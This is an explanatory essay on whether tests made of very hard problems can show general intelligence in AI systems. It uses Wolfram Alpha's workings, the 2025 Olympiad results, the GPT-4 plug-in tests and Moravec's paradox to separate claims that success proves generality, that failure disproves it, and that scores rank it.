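# Can Tests Made of Very Hard Problems Show That a System Has General Intelligence?

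## The question and the terms it needs

Wolfram Alpha is a free website that answers typed questions by calculating. Within seconds, it can find a formula for the integral of √(tan x), a problem that stumps most people who once passed a calculus course. But it can't plan a dinner for six when one guest eats no meat and the oven holds a single dish, which most adults could do.

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) often judge a system by running it on a collection of very hard problems, such as the integral, and publishing the share it solves. Some readers take a high share as a sign of general intelligence, roughly the all-round competence that a person brings to a dinner, a tax form or a new job. Critics reply that Wolfram Alpha solves very hard problems too, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. How strong that reply is depends on how such a tool works, what "general"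 means, and which claim about test scores the critic is attacking.

### What happens when Wolfram Alpha answers a question

Wolfram Research, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's software company, opened Wolfram Alpha in May 2009. InfoQ's *Wolfram Alpha* (2009), a report from that month, listed four components: a pipeline for checking and organising data, a body of algorithms, a language processor and a program that lays out the results. It reported more than 10 trillion pieces of data and more than 50,000 types of algorithm. The site answers from this data instead of searching the web. Company staff select the data, mostly from primary sources, and put it into a form a program can calculate with.

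Suppose the user types "integrate x^2 e^x". The parser, the part that handles language, translates this into Integrate[x^2 E^x, x], an expression in the company's own programming language, Wolfram Language. Different wordings of a request can produce identical code, and TechRadar's *How the hell does Wolfram Alpha work?* gives the example of "Birmingham windspeed" and a polite full sentence asking for the same thing. When a word has two meanings, the stored data help the parser choose between them. In *Wolfram|Alpha at 10*, Wolfram (2019) gives the example of "apple", which the parser takes to mean the fruit in "apple vitamin C" and the company in "apple net income".

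Next the program evaluates the expression. A student would solve this integral by using integration by parts twice. Wolfram Research's *The Internals of the Wolfram System* describes a different procedure, which is to write down the most general form the answer could take, with unknown coefficients, then differentiate it and choose the coefficients so that the result matches the original function. The company says this procedure needs "no special cleverness". For x²eˣ the general form is (ax² + bx + c)eˣ. Its derivative is (ax² + (2a + b)x + (b + c))eˣ, which equals x²eˣ only if a = 1, 2a + b = 0 and b + c = 0. So b = −2 and c = 2, and the integral is (x² − 2x + 2)eˣ plus a constant. If x² is replaced with x²⁰, the student has to integrate by parts twenty times, while the program solves twenty-one simple linear equations.

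The working code is much longer than this example suggests. Wolfram Research's *Some Notes on Internal Implementation* puts the integration function at about 500 pages of Wolfram Language and 600 pages of C. The function uses an extended version of the Risch algorithm for much of its work. This procedure, from 1968, determines whether an integral has a formula in familiar functions and, if so, produces it. The company claims that its methods cover every indefinite integral in Gradshteyn and Ryzhik, a standard book of tables. But the computer scientist Richard Fateman points out in *Symbolic Integration*, a set of university lecture slides, that the Risch algorithm relies on rules of thumb to tell whether an expression equals zero, and that on most problems it may run for a while and then give up. So the tool fails on some integrals, though it still integrates better than nearly everyone who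 has taken calculus.

Last, the layout program arranges the output in boxes, which the company calls pods. In a sample response that Wolfram|Alpha provides for programmers, the query "population of France" produces five pods. The first restates the query as the parser interpreted it, so a user can see whether the parser misread it. About three years after the launch, Wolfram published a collection of misreadings. In one, which engineers had fixed by then, someone typed "guinea pigs" and the program reported 86,431 pigs in the country of Guinea.

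The dinner falls outside this sequence. The program can supply useful facts, such as the nutrients in a dish or the cooking time for a turkey of a given weight. Wolfram notes that the cooking time comes from solving a differential equation. But the parser cannot turn the request into an expression whose value is a good dinner for these six people. The user still has to choose the dishes, schedule them around one oven and change the plan when a guest cancels.

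### Working definitions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. For example, a benchmark could consist of ten integrals, with one point for each correct formula.

The "system" is whatever produces the answers, and it may be more than one program. In February 2026, Wolfram's *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* offered his company's technology to the makers of large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, so that a model could call it for exact calculation. A chatbot that sends its integrals to such a tool and copies back the results will score about as well as the tool does. That score measures the chatbot and the tool together, and the chatbot may have contributed little beyond recognising the integrals.

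A narrow system is competent only in the kind of task its makers built it for. A chess engine is the clearest example. Wolfram Alpha is also narrow, even though its subjects range from chemistry to shipwrecks and yoga poses, because it handles them all in the same way, by turning a short question into a calculation with stored data and methods. It doesn't pick up new subjects by itself; staff add them. Wolfram reports that some subjects, including military conflicts, took many years to add, and he thinks a human expert always has to take part. In *The Story of the Making of Wolfram|Alpha*, a conference talk given a year after the launch, Wolfram (2010) said, "We certainly haven't created AI". He said his team was in a sense cheating on physics problems, because the program sets up the known equations and solves them with none of the reasoning a person would go through.

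A working definition of general intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The definition includes learning because an adult who has never seen an integral sign is no less generally intelligent if she could learn calculus. Without the requirement to handle unfamiliar tasks, a long enough list of separately prepared skills would qualify. Rival definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how good the performance must be.

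### Two kinds of hard-problem test

A hard-problem test is a benchmark whose makers chose the tasks for their difficulty. They can pick problems that are hard for people, such as competition mathematics or difficult integrals, or problems that current AI systems fail, whether or not people find them hard.

Wolfram Alpha's history has examples of both. The integrals are hard for people, but the program also reportedly failed to answer a question that a child with a globe could. In a 2011 comment on Wolfram's essay *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, a reader named Marko complained that he had asked it whether the Atlantic or the Pacific has the greater area. It returned a page of data about both oceans, with the areas mixed in with the bordering countries, but didn't say which was larger. This is one user's report, and the software has changed a great deal since, but a Wolfram Research employee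 who replied to him conceded that longer questions could confuse the program.

Someone could build a test out of a system's failures by collecting cases like Marko's. The company already does something similar. Each day, its staff gather the inputs that the parser could not interpret, then extend the data and the parser to handle them. If one day's list were used as a benchmark, that day's Wolfram Alpha would score zero, because the list contains only inputs it failed to interpret. A later version would do better, and a different system or a ten-year-old might find the whole list easy.

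The two ways of choosing problems can select the same one. An open question in mathematics, for example, is hard for people, and systems fail it until one of them solves it. But a reader who doesn't know how the test's makers chose the problems cannot tell whether a low score is new information about the system or just the result of choosing problems that systems fail.

### Three claims about scores

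Talk about hard-problem tests tends to run three claims together:

- The success claim: a system that solves all the problems has general intelligence.
- The failure claim: a system that fails any of the problems lacks general intelligence.
- The measurement claim: of two systems, the one with more general intelligence gets the higher score.

Fateman's slides present a 1960s version of the success claim as an exercise in finding flaws. In this version, humans are intelligent, and first-year MIT students especially so. These students study integral calculus, so solving its problems requires intelligence, so a computer that solves them is intelligent. The program in the background was SAINT, James Slagle's Symbolic Automatic Integrator, which approached the problems somewhat as a student would and took about a minute on each, also much like a student. One flaw is in the last step, because people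 needing intelligence to do something does not mean that everything that does it is intelligent. For example, the method of unknown coefficients reaches the students' answers without their tricks.

The failure claim means that every generally intelligent system solves all the problems. This is the converse of the success claim and doesn't follow from it, just as "all mammals are whales" doesn't follow from "all whales are mammals". If the problems were hard integrals, the failure claim would imply that most people lack general intelligence.

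A small example with invented numbers shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose that, out of a hundred very different kinds of task, an integral solver can do or learn to do 2, a household assistant program 40, a cook 90 and an engineer 95. In this example, 80 or more counts as general intelligence. All four take five tests of ten problems each.

| Test | Solver (2) | Assistant (40) | Cook (90) | Engineer (95) | Success claim | Failure claim | Measurement claim |
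|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard integrals | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | false | false | false |
| Everyday questions | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | false | true | false |
| Running a building site | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | true | false | false |
| Household accounts | 6 | 3 | 10 | 10 | true | true | false |
| Errands in a strange town | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | true | false | true |

The assistant gets full marks on the everyday questions without being general, so success on them doesn't show generality. Failure does show a lack of it, since both people get everything right and only the solver makes mistakes. Nobody can do well on the building site without wide competence, but failure there doesn't show a lack of generality, because the cook is general and fails at most of it. The household accounts separate the general from the rest without error, but still rank the solver above the assistant because they contain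 so many sums. On the errands, scores match breadth exactly, yet the cook, who is general, misses two.

The table has no row in which the measurement claim is true and the success claim is false, and with these four test-takers it could not have one. If the scores rank a group correctly and someone in it is general, the top scorer must be general, and nobody below the line for generality can tie for first. The combination is possible only in a group with no general member. If only the solver and the assistant took a sixth test and scored 4 and 10, the ranking would be correct and the assistant would have full marks, though it can do only 40 of the hundred kinds of task. A company that compares only its own successive models could be in this position. Its rising scores might track real gains in breadth, but a perfect score for the last model would not show that it had crossed the line.

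## The argument from Wolfram Alpha and its use in debate

Critics who bring up Wolfram Alpha are offering a counterexample to the success claim, the idea that a system which solves a set of hard problems must have general intelligence. Written out, the narrow-tool argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Wolfram Alpha solves problems that most people cannot solve.
2. Wolfram Alpha is not generally intelligent.
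3. So solving problems that most people cannot solve is not sufficient for general intelligence.

### What the argument proves

The hard integrals support the first premise. The second premise holds under any definition of general intelligence that requires a wide range of abilities. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for general intelligence in a machine, as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten areas. A tool that can't plan a dinner lacks that versatility, however well it solves integrals. Wolfram Alpha's makers acknowledged its failures on the product's official blog, where they called the misreadings they had collected "artificial stupidity" and blamed part of it on the program trying too hard to give a result.

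In its broadest form, the success claim is that anything that solves problems most people cannot is generally intelligent. The argument's premises are that Wolfram Alpha solves such problems and that it is not generally intelligent. If both premises are true, the claim is false, because one counterexample refutes a universal claim, just as the platypus refutes "no mammal lays eggs".

But success can be evidence of general intelligence without guaranteeing it. Someone who wakes up to a wet road is right to think it more likely that it rained, even though a street-cleaning lorry could have wet the road. The argument also doesn't show that a particular high scorer lacks general intelligence. The engineer in the earlier example had general intelligence and solved seven of the ten integrals.

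Wolfram Alpha is also a counterexample only to claims about problems it can solve. Suppose someone says that any system which solves all six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad has general intelligence. Wolfram Alpha doesn't refute this, because the Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, requires written proofs of a kind that Wolfram Alpha doesn't produce. A critic can still argue by analogy. People once took skill at integration as a sign of intelligence, then a narrow program turned out to have that skill, so the same may happen with Olympiad proofs. This is a reason for suspicion, and its strength depends on how similar the two cases are. Most of the disagreement is about this analogy, since few people would defend the broadest claim.

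### Who has used it

People who make the argument often name a pocket calculator instead of Wolfram Alpha. The computer scientist Andrew Ng did so in *AGI Progress Report*, a letter to readers of his newsletter. He wrote that the latest language models had some superhuman abilities, "just as a calculator exhibits superhuman abilities in arithmetic". He also said that some people had overestimated the technology behind two earlier systems, IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Ng concluded that the models of the day were far from AGI. He based this on the many things that people could learn and the models could not, rather than on the comparison with a calculator.

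In an April 2025 online debate about whether AGI would exist by 2030, a writer arguing that it would not remarked that a calculator is superintelligent on the wrong benchmark. The writer also cited AlphaGo's Elo rating, a number calculated from a player's wins and losses. The rating shot up between 2014 and 2017, and nobody took this as progress towards AGI. The writer then said that essentially all language model benchmarks are like AlphaGo's rating because each measures a narrow skill. The two examples show that a rising score may reflect a narrow skill, but they don't establish that this is true of essentially all language model benchmarks. Somebody would have to examine the other benchmarks to find out.

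In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that models still in development had solved five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, enough for an unofficial gold medal. A reader commented on a newsletter article about the results that Wolfram Alpha had seemed to have superhuman maths skills for years, including explanations, "without upending the universe". The reader suggested adding "on school tests" to such headlines, after the old joke that headlines about medical breakthroughs should end with "in mice". They agreed that the results were interesting and objected only to the suggestion that they meant more than that heavy engineering can produce a powerful tool.

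Several researchers made versions of the argument in 2026. In January, the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) pointed out that a pass in the bar exam predicts a competent lawyer because the exam was built for human candidates. It likened inferring understanding from an AI system's score to concluding that a calculator "understands" mathematics. In February, the AI scientist Yann LeCun said at a summit in India that AI could pass the bar exam and excel in mathematical Olympiads, but that no car could teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can (Gairola, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, 2026). His version pointed to a missing ability rather than to a narrow tool.

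Also in early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response to an essay in *Nature* claiming that AGI was already here. They accused people who make such claims of confusing high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. The abstract of their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, lists correct solutions to open mathematical problems among the evidence that others had offered. Their objection therefore applies even to problems that are too hard for professional mathematicians.

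Fletcher and Khan (2026) gave the argument its fullest treatment in *Pathways to AGI*, a report from Salford Business School in May. They point out that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any single person for at least a decade, yet nobody has described it as AGI. They add that Excel calculates complex financial equations instantly, and that software has been superhuman at narrow jobs for decades without anyone calling it general. They conclude that high benchmark scores are probably necessary for a claim of AGI, but not sufficient.

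The narrow-tool argument, which uses calculators and search engines as examples, does not support the claim that doing well on the tests is "probably necessary" for general intelligence. That is a form of the failure claim, that a system which does badly on the tests lacks general intelligence.

### The Olympiad systems wrote proofs

Defenders of the Olympiad results can answer that, unlike Wolfram Alpha, the systems read problems in ordinary language and wrote out proofs. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* relayed reports that the two gold-medal models worked purely in natural language and used no symbolic tools while solving the problems, although such tools may have been used in their training.

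Proving that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n shows how a proof differs from a calculation. A calculating program can confirm it for n = 2, 3 and 4, where the values are 6, 24 and 60, and for as many more numbers as anyone likes, but it can never check them all. The proof rewrites n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers, of which at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Wolfram Alpha will factorise the expression if asked, but the user has to see that factorising would help. An Olympiad problem can need a whole chain of such ideas, which the contestant has to find without being told.

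The difference weakens the analogy with integration, where one general procedure covers a huge number of cases. But a system that could prove any true statement in mathematics and do nothing else would still be narrow. Chess and Go both once seemed to require something like general intelligence. In *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, a 2026 blog post, yifank suggests that these games turned out to be "narrow enough to be solved" and expects people to think of Olympiad gold in the same way.

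There are also doubts about how the systems got their results. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, explained in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that models often write many solutions to a problem, grade them and submit the best. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only the strongest paper. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said his organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped.

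Some other entrants worked in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, instead of ordinary language. The start-up Harmonic published proofs of five of the problems, and ByteDance's system solved four, enough for a silver medal. Riehl notes that the questions first had to be written in a form these models could handle, and that the models then needed days. Only half of the defence holds for these systems, because they wrote real proofs but depended on a translation into formal language, as Wolfram Alpha does.

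### Abilities outside mathematics

Another answer is that the language models that do well at mathematics can also write computer code, translate between languages and summarise a contract. Wolfram Alpha has nothing like this range. Fletcher and Khan concede the point, writing that with current models a single system now performs plausibly in a wide range of contexts.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a language model is only a very large calculator, a view discussed in Scientific American's 2026 podcast *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* The models' mistakes in arithmetic are also evidence against that view. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* gave the example of 4596 × 4859, for which a pocket calculator gives 22,331,964 and ChatGPT gave 22,325,364. In early 2026, Omni Calculator gave four models 500 practical maths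 problems, and *AI still can't add up* (2026) reported scores of 72.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 60.2 for Grok 4.1, 55.2 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 54.0 for ChatGPT 5.2. A company that makes calculators has an interest in such a result, and newer models may do better. But a calculator that got almost half its sums wrong would be no use, so if these models are useful, it must be for something other than arithmetic.

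This answer does not support hard-problem tests, though, because its evidence of generality is the translation and the code. Somebody who had seen only a gold medal in mathematics would not know whether the system could translate a sentence.

In July 2025, it wasn't clear that any one system had both a wide range of abilities and the skill to win Olympiad gold. The gold-medal models were unreleased, so outsiders could not try them on other tasks. The models that the public could try had shown range but did badly on the Olympiad. Riehl reports that MathArena, a group that runs AI systems on competition problems, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and two OpenAI models, and that none produced a single completely correct solution. It was reasonable to guess that the unreleased models could also translate, but that guess was based on the same companies' other products and got no further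 support from the Olympiad score.

A year later, the argument had moved on to whether such range was reliable. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* (August 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, repeated his prediction that "facility in math doesn't guarantee universality". Astra had just solved several open mathematical problems, but Marcus doubted that it would reliably extract numbers from any PDF file or write usable scripts for a physicist's YouTube channel. He hadn't tested these predictions, but they are worth testing, because doing such jobs well would be better evidence of Astra's range than proving another theorem.

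### The charge of moving the goalposts

A more hostile answer is that people can use this argument to dismiss anything a machine does. When IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had used brute force and understood nothing. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine solves a problem, people stop counting the problem as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that people tend to regard a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works. Writers on the subject call this tendency the AI effect.

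Defenders of recent models make the same complaint. After Astra solved ten open problems in August 2026, a post titled *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reminded readers that people used to gloat about this. In September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", meaning Astra, and Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticised both men. It noted that Huang had never defined AGI, while Marcus had helped to write a definition and then shifted the debate to ten other requirements, several closer to superintelligence.

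Whether the complaint is fair depends on how a critic supports the second premise, that the system isn't generally intelligent. For Wolfram Alpha, the premise has independent support, since anyone can ask it to plan a dinner and see that it fails. The argument is empty if the critic's only reason is that a machine did the task, or that engineers can explain how, because such a critic would say the same of a machine that did everything people do. So it is fair to ask critics to name ordinary tasks that the system fails. LeCun named learning to drive in 20 hours, and people can hold him to that test if a later system passes it.

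Dropping a task from the list of signs of intelligence can also be a reasonable response to evidence. Before chess programs existed, every strong chess player was a person with a person's other abilities, so nobody could tell whether chess required those abilities. Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Someone who changed their mind about chess in 1997 was learning from the result. The complaint does fit a critic who promised beforehand to accept some result as proof and then refused to when it came.

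The argument also loses force as the list of tasks gets longer, because a collection of achievements may be enough to show general intelligence even if no single one is. Wolfram Alpha shows that solving hard integrals is not enough, and AlphaGo shows the same for playing Go. Neither is a counterexample to the claim that a system has general intelligence if it can integrate, play Go, translate, write contracts and learn to drive, because neither does all of these things. The critic would need a narrow tool that did, and it is hard to say what would make such a tool narrow.

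Some critics make a different objection, which is easy to miss in the comparison with Wolfram Alpha. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), a blog post from February, relays three complaints from the researcher Valerio Capraro, including that completely different processes can produce the same output. Wolfram Alpha differs from a student in process, since it solves linear equations where the student integrates by parts, and in range, since the student can also cook. Only the difference in range matters to this argument, because under the working definition, a system that could do or learn everything a person can would be generally intelligent whatever process it used.

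The mathematician Terence Tao also objects to how current AI solves problems rather than to the range of problems it can solve. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*, he describes current AI as solving complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may draw on chance, raw computing power or training data. His proposed label keeps "general" and replaces "intelligence", whereas someone making the narrow-tool argument would question "general" first.

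### GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha

The narrow tool and the language model can also work together. In March 2023, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, and Wolfram announced a plug-in that let the model send queries to Wolfram Alpha and read the replies. That summer, the computer scientists Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested the combination on 105 problems in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*. They also tested GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a plug-in that let it write and run Python programs. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time.

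They wrote the problems and answers before testing began, and started a new chat for almost every problem so that one answer could not influence the next. The problems came in three sets. The 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems combined mostly elementary science with tedious calculation, such as finding the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. The 53 "Calculation-Free" questions required general knowledge and some spatial sense, but no arithmetic. The 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems might come up in a geeky conversation, such as how long someone falling into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would take to reach the singularity.

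In September 2024, Davis repeated the test with o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model (*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, 2024). The model had no access to Wolfram Alpha because OpenAI had ended support for plug-ins that April.

| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha (2023) | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter (2023) | o1-preview (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
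| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| Total | 105 | 53.25 | 58 | 90 |

Random guessing would have earned about 22.6 points on the Calculation-Free set, where most questions offered two choices. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha scored only 8.1 points above that, out of a possible 30.4. Davis and Aaronson thought people would find these questions easy. One was whether two people could each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. They can, because the lake is long, but both versions of GPT-4 said no. Another eight were about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. Davis and Aaronson thought anyone with a primary-school understanding of the subject could answer them, but GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha got only two right.

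Both versions did solve a problem that strong students would find difficult. The task was to find the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The answer is the product ½ × ¾ × ⅞ and so on for a hundred factors, or about 0.289.

Many of the errors arose in the exchange between GPT-4 and Wolfram Alpha. For one problem, GPT-4 sent 40 unsuccessful queries about the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without the plug-in, and then stopped trying. For another, Wolfram Alpha returned the right answer in metres, and GPT-4 failed to convert it to astronomical units in eight calls. Even on the grid problem, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator, and GPT-4 did not request a decimal. GPT-4 also sent pointless queries, such as "F = m*a; F", which returned "a m".

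Davis and Aaronson judged the overall performance to be about that of a middling undergraduate, but with strengths and weaknesses unlike any student's. They called their test sets small and haphazard, and wrote that even a perfect score for one system and total failure for the other would hardly show that the first was better in general. They considered GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha much stronger than Wolfram Alpha alone, which they found very brittle in handling English. This was an informed opinion, since they hadn't tested Wolfram Alpha alone on the problems. They had also run only a few tests on GPT-4 without plug-ins, so nobody knows how many of the 53.25 points Wolfram Alpha added.

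The jump to 90 points is easier to explain, because o1-preview was given the same problems and had no Wolfram Alpha. However, the problems and answers had been online for a year, though Davis doubted that this mattered much. He also ran only three of the twelve questions about whether a list of cities goes clockwise around the map, and credited the model with all twelve after seeing that it had found a formula that worked. Without the other nine, it would still have 81 points.

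### Whose ability the score measures

When GPT-4 and Wolfram Alpha answer together, the score measures the combined system. The transcripts in Aaronson and Davis's *"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems* (2023) show how much the division of work between the two could vary from one problem to the next.

When GPT-4 was asked how big a black hole the Earth would make if it collapsed, it identified the right technical term, sent Wolfram Alpha the query "Schwarzschild radius of Earth", and reported the result, 8.87 millimetres. For the fall into the Milky Way's black hole, Wolfram Alpha looked up the hole's radius, r, as 12.73 million kilometres. GPT-4 supplied the formula for the falling time, πr/2c, where c is the speed of light, which gave 66.7 seconds. The third question was how close a person could get to two merging black holes before the gravitational waves killed them. GPT-4 correctly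 answered, without calling Wolfram Alpha, that other forces would kill the person first. The mark scheme gave one point for each answer.

GPT-4 and Wolfram Alpha scored zero on another problem, which asked how high an aeroplane would have to fly for a passenger to notice 10 degrees of the Earth's curvature. The right answer is 98.4 kilometres. GPT-4 sent Wolfram Alpha the wrong formula, and Wolfram Alpha evaluated it correctly and returned about 66,728 kilometres, the height at which the whole Earth would look 10 degrees wide.

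Running each part alone would show what each contributes. One problem asked how far Stirling's approximation, a shortcut for large factorials, is from the true value of 10 factorial. GPT-4 without plug-ins set up the formulas correctly but miscalculated the approximation, and its answer was more than 3 million. With Wolfram Alpha, it made six calls, three of which failed, and got the correct answer of about 30,100. Aaronson and Davis made this comparison for only some of the problems, and a single published benchmark score doesn't include it.

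These transcripts are most informative about general intelligence where GPT-4 had to choose what to ask, put it in a form the tool accepted and judge whether the reply made sense. A system needs those skills for any tool, including one it has never seen. The arithmetic reveals little about generality, because Wolfram Alpha could do it in 2009. So the reason for a rise in score matters. Better calculation makes the pair more useful but perhaps no more general, while better choices about when and how to calculate might carry over to other work.

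Later tools have made it harder to tell whether a correct answer comes from the model or the tool. In February 2026, Wolfram offered language models a tool that adds the results of calculations to a model's text as the model writes it, a method Wolfram calls computation-augmented generation. According to Wolfram's *Tools for AIs*, the tool also writes the Wolfram Language code for each request. In 2023, GPT-4 often failed to translate requests into that code. A model that uses the new tool can avoid such failures without being any better at translating requests itself.

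Research mathematics also raises the problem of deciding which part of a system deserves credit for a result. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* reports that researchers have in recent years combined language models with existing mathematical software to search through possibilities that would exhaust a person. The post describes a language-model tool that applied and extended existing techniques to look for evidence against a conjecture. It quotes a mathematician named Bloom, who attributed the AI's successes to superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Neither quality is trivial, but to judge how general the system is, a reader would have to know which parts of the search the model directed and which the other software carried out.

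Using a tool is not cheating, and an accountant is no less intelligent for using a calculator. A fair comparison gives both sides the same help. Davis did this when he compared o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator, and with Wikipedia for looking up constants and geography. Riehl objected to the Olympiad results on the same basis, because the students could not write many solutions and submit the best. If a person and a system both have Wolfram Alpha, any difference in their scores has to come from something other than the integrals.

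## Difficulty: hard for people, hard for machines

A problem's difficulty depends on the kind of solver as well as the problem. Wolfram Alpha can easily find the integral of √(tan x), which is hard for most people, but it cannot make dinner for six, which most people find easy. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of the two problems is harder without saying who or what has to solve them.

People often call a problem "hard" without saying for whom, and they usually mean hard for people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to this in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She responds to the idea that Go is an especially challenging game by asking "Challenging for whom?", since some games that people find easy are much harder than Go for AI systems.

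Calling a problem hard without saying for whom does little harm when everyone taking the test is a person, because people mostly find the same things hard. An adult who can integrate √(tan x) almost certainly knows whether the Atlantic or the Pacific is larger. Concluding that a machine can solve easy problems because it solved hard ones would require evidence that it finds things hard in roughly the same order as people do.

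### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained it by evolution. Natural selection has had about a billion years to improve the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving, and perhaps less than 100,000 years to improve abstract thought. On this view, arithmetic feels harder than seeing, even though it takes far less computation, because brains are much better at seeing. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reprints a passage in which Moravec recalls a different explanation from the early 1970s, when some people who had written successful reasoning programs seemed to suspect that robotics was going badly because it attracted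 less able researchers.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, summed up the problem as "easy things are hard". He explained in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that this surprises people because "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Someone who multiplies 47 by 38 on paper notices every step and could write them down for a programmer. But if she spots her sister in a crowd, she can't say how she did it, so the programmer has nothing to copy. Moravec explained why such skills need so much machinery, and Minsky's point adds a reason people overlook it.

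The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox can predict what will be easy or hard for AI. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as counting to twenty, or hard for both, such as forecasting share prices, but neither kind makes an interesting paradox. The paradox's examples also go out of date. Rodney Brooks once cited telling a coffee cup from a chair as something that four-year-olds do effortlessly and early AI ignored, and ordinary image software can now do it. How long ago a human ability evolved is therefore a poor guide to what machines will do next. Even so, the effort a task takes a person is weak evidence of how hard it is to program.

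Brooks also wrote that early researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging". His examples included chess, symbolic integration and proving theorems. Narrow programs have since done well at all of these.

### Chess and IQ tests

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Good players plan, weigh risks and guess what an opponent intends, so it was natural to expect that a machine would have to do the same.

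Deep Blue beat Kasparov mostly by searching. This kind of program lists the legal moves, the possible replies, and so on, then scores the positions at the end of each line for things like pieces and the safety of the king. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side will choose its best option, and so lowers the score of a move that wins a knight but lets the opponent take a queen. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It could not have played draughts without new rules and a new scoring formula, let alone done anything outside board games. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) counts chess and logical reasoning among the former pinnacles of human intelligence that relatively simple algorithms have conquered.

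IQ tests are a more awkward case because psychologists designed them to measure general ability. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that took such tests. It recognised common types of question, such as finding the next number in a sequence, and applied a routine for each type. Given 2, 5, 8, 11, for example, a routine only has to subtract neighbouring numbers, find that the gap is always 3, and add 3 to get 14. The program scored close to the human average of 100 on several published tests, but well below it on others.

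This program could only answer IQ questions, whereas a person who scores 100 can also follow a conversation, cook and learn a new job.

### Integrals that are hard for one program and easy for another

The best-known test of software on integrals comes from Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*. It included Mathematica, Wolfram Research's desktop program, which uses the same language as Wolfram Alpha. Lample and Charton needed problems with known answers, so they made them backwards. They generated a random function, differentiated it, which a computer can always do quickly, and set the derivative as the problem. One of their functions was sin⁻¹(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²), and its derivative is

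(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

Deriving this expression from the function is routine, but recovering the function from it is hard for a person because the expression under the root gives little hint of where it came from.

With 30 seconds for each problem, Mathematica solved 84.0 per cent of 500 such integrals. The rival programs Maple and Matlab solved 67.4 and 65.2 per cent. A neural network that Lample and Charton had trained on millions of worked examples solved 98.4 per cent with one answer per problem, and 99.6 per cent when it could give ten and a checker picked out any correct one. The time limit caused only about a fifth of Mathematica's failures. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) points out that the published scores count timeouts together with wrong answers, although only the network should give wrong answers.

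Mathematica failed to solve the integral above, but it found the answer when Lample and Charton rewrote the expression under the root in the equivalent form 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)². So difficulty can depend on how a problem is written, as well as on which solver attempts it.

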